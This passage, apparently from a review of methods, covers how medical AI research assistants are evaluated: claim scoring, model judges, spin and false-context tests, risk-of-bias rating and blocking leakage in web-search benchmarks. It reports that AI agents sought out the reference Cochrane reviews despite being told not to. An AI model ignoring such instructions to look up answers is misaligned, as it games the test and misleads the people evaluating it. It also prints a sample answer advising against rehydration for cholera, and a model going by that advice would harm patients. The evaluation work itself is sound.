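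| Label | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Three trials followed people for two years after two doses. (There were two.) | One dose does not prevent severe cholera. (It reduced severe cases by 63% over six months.) |
| Not supported | India licensed Shanchol in 2009. | Vaccinated people with watery diarrhoea do not need rehydration. |
| Not supported | The World Health Organization prequalified it in 2011. | Vaccinated families can safely drink untreated water. |
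| Not supported | Its manufacturer was based in Hyderabad. | Shanchol also prevents typhoid. |

Both answers have an F1 of 0.52. Answer A has a miscount and some harmless trivia, while B advises against rehydration, which could kill someone, since untreated severe cholera can be fatal within hours. That advice does not even count as a contradiction if the review does not discuss treatment.

### Unsupported claims and long answers

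The three unsupported claims in answer A are true, but they lower its precision because a review of trials would not usually include licensing dates. Across the systems that Jung and colleagues tested, 35% to 70% of claims were not supported and only 3% to 8% were contradicted, so most of the lost precision came from claims that could have been true or false. Their model judge was also given only the abstract and the plain-language summary, so it could reject a correct detail that appeared only in the full review. A fairer method would check unsupported claims again, against the sources the answer cites, and report separately those that fail both checks.

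An answer's length also affects its score. The reference conclusions in SciConBench average about 10 claims, while the systems' answers averaged between 16 and 54. Jung and colleagues found that longer answers tended to have higher recall and lower precision. This may be partly because the systems were instructed to cover strengths, limitations, gaps and future research, and a short abstract may contain little about these. For example, a four-claim answer that is fully supported and covers half of the cholera reference has an F1 of 0.67. A 40-claim answer that covers the whole reference, with 16 claims supported and none contradicted, has an F1 of 0.57. A clinician might well prefer the second answer if the other 24 claims turned out to be true.

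Extra length also reduces the penalty for each contradiction. One contradicted claim multiplies precision by 0.90 in a ten-claim answer, but by 0.98 in a 50-claim answer. But longer answers are more likely to contain a contradiction. For example, if each claim independently has a 3% chance of being contradicted, about 60% of 30-claim answers will have at least one contradicted claim. Jung and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers with a contradiction, which is easier to interpret than precision.

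The average F1 can be lower than both average precision and average recall without any error in the calculation. If one answer has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse, average precision and average recall are both 0.60, but the average F1 is 0.33 because each answer has an F1 of 0.33.

### Weighting claims by possible harm

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, deal with equal weighting in a scoring method for veterinary answers. A model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm), according to what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score is the share of the total harm potential that belongs to supported claims:

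score = Σ(v × w^p) ÷ Σ(w^p)

Here *w* is the harm rating, *v* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and *p* is 2.426. Kartáč and colleagues chose that exponent so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose the six shared claims about Shanchol are rated 3, answer A's other four claims are rated 1, and answer B's other four are rated 5. Then A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.30.

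But the exponent is a convention, and it makes a claim rated 5 count about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids such arithmetic on the grounds that severity levels have an order but cannot be added. It gives each response the highest severity rating found in it and counts the kinds of risk present. Written examples anchor the scale, with "stop your insulin" rated 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse rated 1.

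*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) also bases its overall result on the worst rating, but it rates clinical validity and potential harm on separate scales. An unjustified test can be clinically unacceptable but harmless, and a defensible treatment can still be risky. Evaluations of research assistants could usefully report the worst harm rating among the wrong or unsupported claims alongside F1. This would distinguish A from B, but not B from an answer with only one dangerous claim.

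Omissions can be dangerous too. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. A panel of 29 physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Failures to recommend an appropriate action made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues therefore weight both precision and recall by severity. They scored recommendations for patients, so the 80% may not apply to summaries of evidence, but recall clearly needs weights as well. In the cholera reference, the serious adverse events arguably deserve more weight than the location of the trials. (Testers can also calculate recall for harms separately.)

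McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, suggest the Tversky index for testers who want to penalize omissions more than wrong additions, or the reverse. The index equals matches ÷ (matches + α × wrong additions + β × omissions), where the tester sets the weights α and β.

Experts can also set the weights in advance by writing a rubric. This is a scoring key like the one for masks in the previous section, but with more points for the items that matter most. A cholera rubric might give three points for reporting that the trials differed widely and subtract ten for advising against rehydration. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which rubrics written for individual questions worked better than general ones. But a rubric only catches errors that the experts anticipated, and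 few would have anticipated typhoid, so it works best alongside a check of every claim.

### How often doctors agree

To find out how reliable the labels are, Jung and colleagues had two doctors label 129 claims for precision and 119 for recall, which took about six minutes per claim. The two doctors agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels, and a third doctor settled the disagreements.

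Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. For precision, the reported figures imply chance agreement of about 36%, so kappa is (0.69 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 0.52. For recall, kappa was 0.66. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

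Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Suppose two doctors label 100 claims. Both call the same 90 supported, and each rejects five claims that the other accepts. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is −0.05 because its formula puts chance agreement at 90.5%. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, it uses 2 × q × (1 − q), where *q* is the average share of one label. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.89. Testers should publish the full table of labels, because readers can't tell from either number that the doctors never agreed on a single unsupported claim. The labels in SciConBench were more balanced, and its AC1 values, 0.55 for precision and 0.67 for recall, were close to kappa.

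Precision is harder to label than recall because the doctors search a whole review and choose among three labels, whereas for recall they read one paragraph and choose between two. Some disagreements were about how strictly to read a hedge. One claim was that extra rehabilitation after a stroke "may provide" added benefits. One doctor accepted it because the text reported better results from more intensive therapy in the later phases of recovery. The other found no statement about extra sessions on top of usual care. Agreement improved after the doctors discussed their first round, with kappa rising from 0.42 to 0.57 for precision and from 0.55 to 0.68 for recall.

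Labelling errors add noise to scores and also bias them. Suppose a scorer gets 85% of labels right, whatever the true label is. An assistant with 90% of its claims truly supported will appear to have 78% (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15), and one with 60% will appear to have 57%. The measured gap is 21 points instead of 30, and testing more questions will not correct this. A tester can use a sample with expert labels to estimate the scorer's error rates, then reverse the calculation to estimate the true percentages.

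### Validating a model judge

Labelling 268 answers of 30 claims each would take about 800 hours at six minutes per claim. Jung and colleagues instead used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which takes about two seconds per claim. Its agreement with the two doctors (average kappa 0.51 for precision and 0.70 for recall) was about as high as their agreement with each other. It matched the final labels 83% of the time for precision and 90% for recall.

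These figures probably overstate the judge's performance slightly, because Jung and colleagues tried many combinations of model, prompt and settings, then reported the best one's results on the same claims they had used to choose it. Only 19 of the claims were contradicted, too few to measure how well the judge detects this label, which is the most important one. If it caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. The judge also sometimes missed medical synonyms. It rejected a claim about antibiotics for "acute rhinosinusitis" because the review used the terms "common cold" and "acute purulent rhinitis", although both doctors accepted the claim. Such errors could lower the score of an assistant that paraphrases freely relative to one that copies the review's wording.

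Other medical studies report mixed results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of model judges. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across the 13 studies compared on this measure, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. Only six of the 134 studies concerned public health, governance or evidence synthesis, so these ranges mostly describe other tasks, such as scoring diagnoses and clinical notes.

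An LLM judge's high agreement score can drop sharply when the test changes. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 after researchers altered them. Judges also tended to reward fluent writing and to mistake an assertive tone for professional credibility, which is a serious flaw in a test of certainty inflation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 articles and reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks. On complex reasoning, judges did no better than experts who disagree with each other.

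A judge that agrees well with clinicians on one criterion may not do so on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges into a jury helped little. Li and colleagues are more optimistic about juries, several of which reached around 90% agreement or more. Testers should validate the scoring of support, contradiction and coverage separately.

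Planting errors is a good way to test a judge. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) takes correct records of AI agents working with patient files and pairs them with copies that contain one of eight types of clinical error. Detection varied by type of error, and medically specialised judges were not necessarily better. For the cholera answer, a tester could change "moderate certainty" to "high", swap the two trials' results or delete the serious adverse events, and count how often the judge notices the change.

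McKinney and colleagues recommend keeping the same judge throughout a study, choosing one from a different model family than the assistants, and having people check a sample of its decisions. A judge from the same family can favour the assistants' answers and miss the same errors they do. Jung and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the judge, although several of the systems they tested also came from OpenAI. Checking claims against a fixed reference leaves less room for favouritism than asking the judge which answer is better, but it would take little work to check for it by rescoring a sample with another company's model.

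### How many answers to test

For a simple error rate, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of answers. If 10% of answers contain a dangerous error, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 50 answers and 4 points with 268. The formula is only approximate in small samples. For 5 errors in 50 answers, an exact method gives an interval from 3% to 22%. If no answers contain a dangerous error, the true rate could still be nearly 6% with 50 answers and about 1% with 268.

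Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so counting each claim separately overstates the sample size. If 50 answers contain 30 claims each, and the correlation between claims from the same answer is 0.1, the 1,500 claims provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. McKinney and colleagues describe bootstrapping, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval. For claim scores, the resampling should draw whole questions rather than individual claims.

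Comparing two assistants takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because the difficulty of each question then largely cancels out. The smallest difference in F1 that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is √(7.85 × variance ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of questions and the variance is of the difference between the two assistants' scores on each question. Jung and colleagues measured a variance of 0.0457 in a pilot with 100 questions. At that variance, the smallest detectable difference is 0.037 with their full set of 268 questions and 0.085 with 50. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 900 questions.

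## Testing judgement on a fixed set of studies

An assistant that gives a wrong answer about Shanchol may never have found the Bangladeshi trial, or it may have found both trials and misjudged them. In a fixed-source test, the tester gives the assistant the studies and switches off web access, so a poor search cannot explain a wrong conclusion. The tester can also alter the studies and check whether the answer changes as it should.

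### How models did on MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence for this kind of test. They gave 25 language models the studies behind each of its 284 questions and asked them to answer each with one of the five labels, from *higher* to *insufficient data*.

They began with 6,709 Cochrane publications from January 2014 to April 2024. Of these, 5,394 had a usable list of included studies, 958 of those had an abstract in the PubMed database for every reference, and 821 of the 958 had no more than 12 references. The annotators went through part of this pool by hand and kept 100 reviews, which draw on 329 articles. Only 114 articles were available in full, so the models saw only the abstracts of the rest.

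The 75% rule required studies with usable numbers to carry at least three-quarters of the weight in the meta-analysis, but it did not require details of how researchers ran those studies. An abstract can give a risk ratio but omit that a third of the patients dropped out. Reviewers often call an effect uncertain because of such flaws, so on some *uncertain effect* questions the models may have lacked the facts that made the reviewers doubtful.

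Polzak and colleagues used two prompts. With the basic prompt, the model gives its reasoning, an answer with citations and a label, but has no definitions of the labels. With the expert-guided prompt, the model takes the role of a Cochrane review author. It first summarises each article's design, patients and findings, and grades the article on a scale from systematic reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion. It then answers from its summaries.

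With the basic prompt, DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62.4% of questions correctly (interval 56.4% to 68.5%). GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4% from memory alone, so it was clearly using the studies. Models were most accurate on questions where the correct label was *higher* or *lower*, and least accurate where it was *uncertain effect*, a label they rarely chose. The expert-guided prompt did not solve this. It cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points, and models still did worse on weak evidence. The prompt's grading scale mostly ranks types of study, so it does little to help distinguish a sound randomised trial from a flawed one.

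For comparison, three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions from the same material, spending about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.7% (43 of 60 answers correct), with a margin of error of at least 11 points, so their lead over the best models could be due to chance.

Small changes to the set-up also change the scores. Shuffling the order of the studies lowered DeepSeek V3's score from 62.4% to 57.2%. Adding three worked examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2%, probably because it had often failed to answer in the required format. On a question about cleaning newborns' umbilical cords, DeepSeek V3 correctly concluded that chlorhexidine lowers mortality, but the scorer marked the answer wrong, apparently because the label was in bold. Even among answers in a valid format, however, only 58% were right on average.

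Most of these results first appeared in Polzak and colleagues' preprint of May 2025. The newest model in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025, so current models would probably score higher. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at structured extraction and appraisal of single papers on microbes and cancer. But the models were still weak at criticising methods and spotting contradictions, and synthesising mixed evidence depends on both.

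### Do the models lack scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism and, unlike human experts, accept findings from poor studies. Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with the share of studies that agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review and 41% when none did.

But a question is harder for anyone when no single study points to the right answer. Suppose three trials each find a risk ratio of 1.20 with an interval from 0.89 to 1.61. None is statistically significant, so a reader who only counts significant results concludes that there is no difference. A fixed-effect meta-analysis of the three gives the same ratio with an interval from 1.01 to 1.42. The same thing happens in one MedEvidence question, about continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders. None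 of the three studies found a significant difference in survival, but the pooled ratio was 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46). The model whose answer Polzak and colleagues print chose *no difference*. It needed to pool the results, and more scepticism would not have helped.

Pooling also requires counting each trial once. The cholera review's 12 articles report only five trials, and an assistant that treats them as 12 separate studies will be too confident. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give too much weight to several articles about the same trial, even when they recognise the connection.

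The measure of agreement is also partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 produced it. Polzak and colleagues gave the model one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's label matched the review's. For a question with a single study, full agreement therefore means that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly from the same article, so a high score is expected. Many questions rest on few studies. The 203 that Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) reused in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* had an average of 2.2 trials each. Two clinicians repeated the exercise on 50 questions each and matched DeepSeek V3's verdict on agreement 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Other models showed the same trend, so circularity cannot explain all of it, but the gap between 92% and 41% does not measure scepticism.

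The trend with certainty of evidence is also hard to interpret. Questions labelled *uncertain effect* tend to have low-certainty evidence, and models get them wrong, possibly for reasons other than the low certainty. Comparing questions that have the same label but different certainty ratings would be fairer.

Individual answers are more informative than the averages, and some show misplaced trust. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, the fall in fatigue was statistically significant in the drug group but not in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. The Cochrane reviewers correctly compared the two groups with each other and found no difference. On a question about testing pupils for COVID-19 instead of sending them home, the reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval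 was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but mentioned neither problem and answered *no difference*.

In other cases the same model was too cautious. Three stroke-prevention trials compared drug treatment with a device that closes a hole in the heart, and none found a significant difference in its main analysis. DeepSeek V3 chose *uncertain effect* because one trial had found a benefit in a secondary analysis. Most of the other models correctly chose *no difference*.

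DeepSeek V3 also got a question about the cholera vaccine Dukoral wrong. The question specified a comparison with placebo, but the model compared two doses with three and so answered *higher*. Its text did include a detail that the Cochrane abstract omits. In one of the two trials, two doses gave no protection (an efficacy of −4%), and efficacy reached 61% only after a booster. A clinician would want to know this, but a score based on labels doesn't reflect it.

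The models sometimes repeated a paper's conclusion without checking the analysis behind it, and they were poor at combining results. Accuracy alone cannot separate these two problems, and the errors do not establish a general lack of scepticism. A more direct test would be to change one feature of the studies, keep the rest the same and check whether the answer changes.

### The same trial in flattering words

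Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on 22 models, using 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant difference in their main outcomes. Each abstract came in two versions of similar length, the original with spin and a neutral rewrite, with the treatment's name masked in both. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

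Both versions describe the same trial, so the ratings should be almost equal. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The difference was 0.71 among clinicians and researchers who did the same task for a study published in 2014, and every model was more susceptible to spin than these experts were.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the two versions sometimes contain different results. In one pair, about detecting abnormal cells on the cervix, the neutral version gives detection rates of 19.9% and 21.8% for all the women, not a significant difference. Yun and colleagues' excerpt of the spun version gives a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal tests and mentions that the rates were similar among women with more serious abnormalities, but it has no figure for all the women. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit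 at 7 with spin and 3 without. A careful reader of the spun version would have asked for the overall result, but could not have known it.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Average accuracy was 67%, against 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet even the models that scored above 80% were more easily swayed than the experts. When the models were prompted to look for spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14. These results are better evidence about scepticism than the MedEvidence averages, because they show that models can recognise spin and still be swayed by it.

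None of the 30 trials had a significant main result, so a prompt that made a model rate every treatment lower would also look like an improvement. The test should include trials with a real benefit, to check that their ratings stay high.

Spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote, which is more worrying for a research assistant. When three models rated the treatments from these summaries, the average differences in their ratings ranged from 2.47 to 4.32 points. In a second experiment with 150 abstracts from other fields, the difference in ratings of the abstracts was smaller, at 1.99 points, but GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions and no experts took part. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

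### When the supplied text is false

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave seven models the abstracts behind each of 81 published meta-analyses, usually about 11 per meta-analysis, and asked for a conclusion. Three model judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one. The models' average scores ranged from 2.55 to 3.16 with the true abstracts and from 1.3 to 2.1 with only the title. When Ha and colleagues negated the factual claims in every abstract, the scores fell to about 1.

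They interpret this as a failure to reject false evidence. But if all 11 abstracts report that a drug does not work, "these studies found no benefit" is an accurate summary of them. It gets a low score because the judges compare it with the real conclusion. A model can detect the reversal only if its training covered the literature or if the text contradicts itself. A model also shouldn't reject everything that conflicts with its training. In 2007, a model that did so would have dismissed the COURAGE trial of stents. Reversing two of the 11 abstracts would be a better test, since a good answer would report the conflict and look for a cause.

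(The small differences between models in MedMeta mean little, because o4-mini was both a contestant and a judge, and the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had helped select the meta-analyses. The drop to 1 is too large for this to explain.)

Mo and colleagues compared believable changes with absurd ones. For the 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers, they kept the numbers the same but replaced the treatment's name, in both the question and the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

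The correct response depends on what replaces the original treatment. A model should accept an invented word, because new drugs have unfamiliar names. If the reports describe an unrelated medicine, the model can summarise them and say that the use is unusual. If they describe mustard gas as saving lives, it should warn the reader that the text cannot be trusted. The nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded similarly to all four kinds of substitute. Even when the models were prompted to be sceptical, swapping the treatment raised the share of *uncertain* answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

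The models' written reasoning seldom contained a warning either. With toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs gave no sign that the model had noticed a problem. One model reasoned that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. The models were more often uncertain without the trial reports, so the reports evidently overrode their prior knowledge.

Mo and colleagues do not claim that a model should always reject such evidence, and they acknowledge that people usually want it to follow the text. The conflict arises partly from the scoring, because a model limited to *higher*, *lower*, *no difference* or *uncertain* cannot indicate both that the reports describe fewer deaths and that they are obviously corrupt. A prose answer can include both, so a tester should score the accuracy of the summary and the presence of a warning separately.

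*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this group of studies, with 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average accuracy was 71.1% on the original questions. When Zhou and colleagues added one false sentence supporting a wrong option, accuracy fell to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Sentences presented as coming from a guideline or another clinical document overturned 69.5% of correct answers, while those presented as a patient's belief overturned 18.5%.

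Models did much better when the prompt included a true statement for the right option as well as false ones for all the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, and only 18.7% of right answers became wrong. For GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, the share of right answers that became wrong was 36.1% with a single false claim and 4.2% with the mix of true and false statements. This is encouraging for questions where an assistant sees both sides, and it suggests that a single bad source does the most damage when nothing contradicts it.

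A prompt that warned three models about misleading context lowered the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web lowered that share from 81.5% to 16.1% on the hardest questions. A smaller Gemini model with web search still changed 40.7% of its correct answers.

The correct response here is to keep the original answer, provided that the added sentence leaves it correct. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 items and judged that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of them. In the rest, changing the answer may have been reasonable. The panel also found serious potential harm in 38.2% of the responses it reviewed. This figure probably overstates the rate for the whole set, because 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with 62% in the full test with one false claim. MedMisBench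 consists mainly of exam-style questions, and choosing an option is simpler than weighing several trials.

A tester can apply these ideas to the two Shanchol trials, with a correct response agreed in advance:

| Change to the trial reports | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Praise the vaccine in the abstracts but leave the results alone | The same conclusion, with the same certainty |
| Rename Shanchol with an invented word | The same conclusion about the renamed vaccine |
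| Replace Shanchol with bleach | A warning that the reports cannot be right, and no endorsement |
| Reverse the Indian trial's conclusion but leave its case counts | A note that the text and the numbers disagree |
| Add a second article about the Indian trial | Still two trials |

### Rating the risk of bias

Reviewers use standard tools from Cochrane to judge the flaws in a trial. The older one, RoB 1, has seven domains, such as how the researchers randomised patients and whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received the treatment. Reviewers rate each domain as low, unclear or high risk of bias. RoB 2, from 2019, has five domains, each rated low, some concerns or high.

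In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials. Its overall RoB 1 rating matched the Cochrane reviewers' rating for 50.7% of the trials. The reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have matched 70.7%. ChatGPT-4o rated 12 of those 53 trials as low risk. It agreed with the reviewers more often on randomisation alone, at 78.7%.

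*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, by Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), has a similar problem. They had OpenAI's o3-mini-high rate 29 trials twice with RoB 2, and treated "some concerns" and "high" as one rating. The model got 73.1% of the domain ratings right in the first run and 75.9% in the second. Based on their counts, always answering "low" would have scored 78.6%. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, the model had extracted the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently, so giving it more text would not have fixed most of its errors.

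Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models on 200 trials in spring 2025, using full articles and, where available, trial protocols. Agreement with the published ratings, measured by kappa, was 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 and only 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2. With RoB 2, the models raised concerns about many trials that the reviewers had rated low risk, but they were bad at identifying the high-risk trials, of which ChatGPT o3 found 55% and Gemini Flash 2.0 found 5%. In the test by Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o tended to be too lenient, so testers cannot assume that models always err in the same direction.

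Human reviewers disagree a lot too. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa between trained people using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20, and Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, cites a value of 0.16 among experienced reviewers. A model's low kappa therefore shows that it disagrees with one set of human ratings, which another team might also have disputed. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had a masked human panel rate 50 trials that ChatGPT-o3 and the original reviewers also rated. With two sets of human ratings, a tester can check whether the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other.

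Results also depend on how finely the test grades risk of bias. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, from September 2026, three models reached 93% to 98% accuracy on randomisation and selective reporting when the ratings were reduced to two categories, but were much less accurate at choosing the exact grade. That would matter for a GRADE rating, where a serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained an open-weight model to assess risk of bias, partly because general models do not link their judgements to the trial report in a way reviewers can trace.

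A tester can avoid disputes over whose rating is right by planting a flaw. For example, they could edit a trial report so that doctors chose who got the drug, when in the original a computer assigned patients at random. In one session, the assistant rates the trial's risk of bias, and its rating for randomisation should change to high. In another, it answers the clinical question, and its conclusion should become less certain even though the risk ratio is the same. The sessions must be separate because asking about flaws first can improve the answer, as it did with spin, and most users will not ask. If only the rating changes, the assistant can recognise the flaw but does not take it into account when it answers.

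## Testing assistants that search the web for themselves

An assistant that searches the web can find the reference answer. If asked about Shanchol, it might open the Cochrane review and reword the risk ratio and certainty rating from the abstract. Its answer would get nearly full marks even though it had not weighed any of the trials. Testers call this problem leakage, and it means the test measures how well the assistant looks up answers rather than how well it judges evidence. The review may also be in the model's training data, in which case the answer leaks even without a search.

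The tester has to block the pages containing the reviews, because telling the assistant to stay away from them is not enough. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that AI agents looked for the Cochrane reviews even though they had been told not to.

### How a clean-room test works

Jung and colleagues built SciConBench for this purpose. A language model writes each question from the stated objective of a Cochrane review. Software adds new reviews every month and replaces those that Cochrane has updated, so the benchmark grew from 9,107 questions in January 2026 to 9,214 by October. Two medical students checked 100 questions and found 92 faithful to the review's objective. One of the unfaithful questions asked both about stem cell injections for knee arthritis and about how a regularly updated review keeps evidence current.

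To limit leakage through training, Jung and colleagues tested the main group of models only on the 268 reviews published after January 2025, when the training data of the most recently trained model ended. The assistants could search Google, open web pages and search the text of open-access papers. In the clean-room version of the test, software removed:

- search results from the Cochrane Library, and any result with "Cochrane" or the review's title in its own title;
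- search results published after the review;
- any web page whose text contained "Cochrane" or the review's title.

These rules would remove the cholera review, which came out in January 2024, along with news stories that name it and the 2025 meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues. The reports of the Indian and Bangladeshi trials would remain available, except on pages that mention Cochrane.

Jung and colleagues checked the filter by reading 150 outputs from the search tools, half of them blocked and half let through. Of the 75 blocked outputs, 70 revealed the answer. The filter blocked the review itself every time, but two of the 75 outputs it let through revealed the answer indirectly, as a news story about the review might.

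They report that the filter caught 97% of leaks (70 of 72), but this figure depends on a sample in which half the outputs had been blocked. The filter blocks a much smaller share in real runs, for example only 6.1% of the page visits by OpenAI's o3-deep-research. In the sample, one of the 25 web pages let through contained a leak. At that rate, the filter would catch only about 59% of the leaking pages that o3-deep-research tried to open. Because 25 pages is such a small sample, the true share of unblocked pages with leaks could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. A tester who wants to know how much gets through should read a few hundred unblocked pages.

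### Scores with and without blocking

The table gives the average F1, which combines factual precision and recall, for eight of the systems. The two "deep research" systems search and read at length before they write. The first six systems date from 2025, and the last two are newer open-weight models whose training data may have included some of the reviews.

| System | No web access | Web, nothing blocked | Web, clean-room |
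|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |

Blocking lowered every score, by between 0.020 and 0.172 in the main group of eight systems. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro dropped the most. It had to use its own search engine, and Jung and colleagues could only give it a date limit and a list of up to 20 addresses to avoid, so its result is not quite comparable with the others. But o3-deep-research, which ran behind the full filter, dropped almost as much (0.170).

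The best clean-room score was 0.337, barely above the 0.332 that GPT-5.1 scored without web access. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with clean-room web access than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 with open web access but lost nearly all of that gain when the filter was on.

With clean-room access, Claude's recall rose from 0.270 to 0.329, so it covered more of the reviewers' conclusions. Its precision fell from 0.464 to 0.350 because its answers grew from about 27 claims to 35, while the number supported by the review stayed at about 13. The extra claims may still have been true, so the lower precision does not prove that searching was useless. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro failed more clearly because its recall also fell.

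Of the 268 questions, 238 were about treatments. Every system but one did worse on these than on the others, which covered topics such as prognosis.

The newest scores are from September 2026, when Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models on 185 reviews published since July 2025. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411 in the clean-room version, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The questions differed from the earlier 268 but were probably not easier, because Kimi K3, the only model to take both tests, scored 0.308 on 100 of the older reviews and 0.323 on the newer set. The lead gpt-6.1-sol holds therefore looks like real progress. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the seven (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264), so a tester who cares mainly about omissions would rank it first even though it was sixth on F1.

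The project's live dashboard, *SciConBench*, is designed to make such comparisons easier. Each month it tests the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories on a fixed core set and on newly published reviews. It also tests three older models on every new set. If their scores fall in the same month as those of the other models, the questions have become harder.

### How high could a score go?

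Jung and colleagues also submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if an assistant had written them. These scored 0.95 on 100 reviews, which shows that the scoring method deducts little from an answer that matches the reference.

The 0.95 figure does not show what a competent expert would score. An independent team could read the same trials, write a sound conclusion with different emphasis and details, and score well below 0.95. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, because a Cochrane review can take more than two years to produce. A rough substitute would be to score the conclusion of another published review on the same question. The cholera review by Xu and colleagues, for example, would lose marks against the Cochrane reference because its efficacy figures differ, although its authors are experts too. If such reviews typically scored about 0.5, then 0.411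 would look much better than it does beside 0.95.

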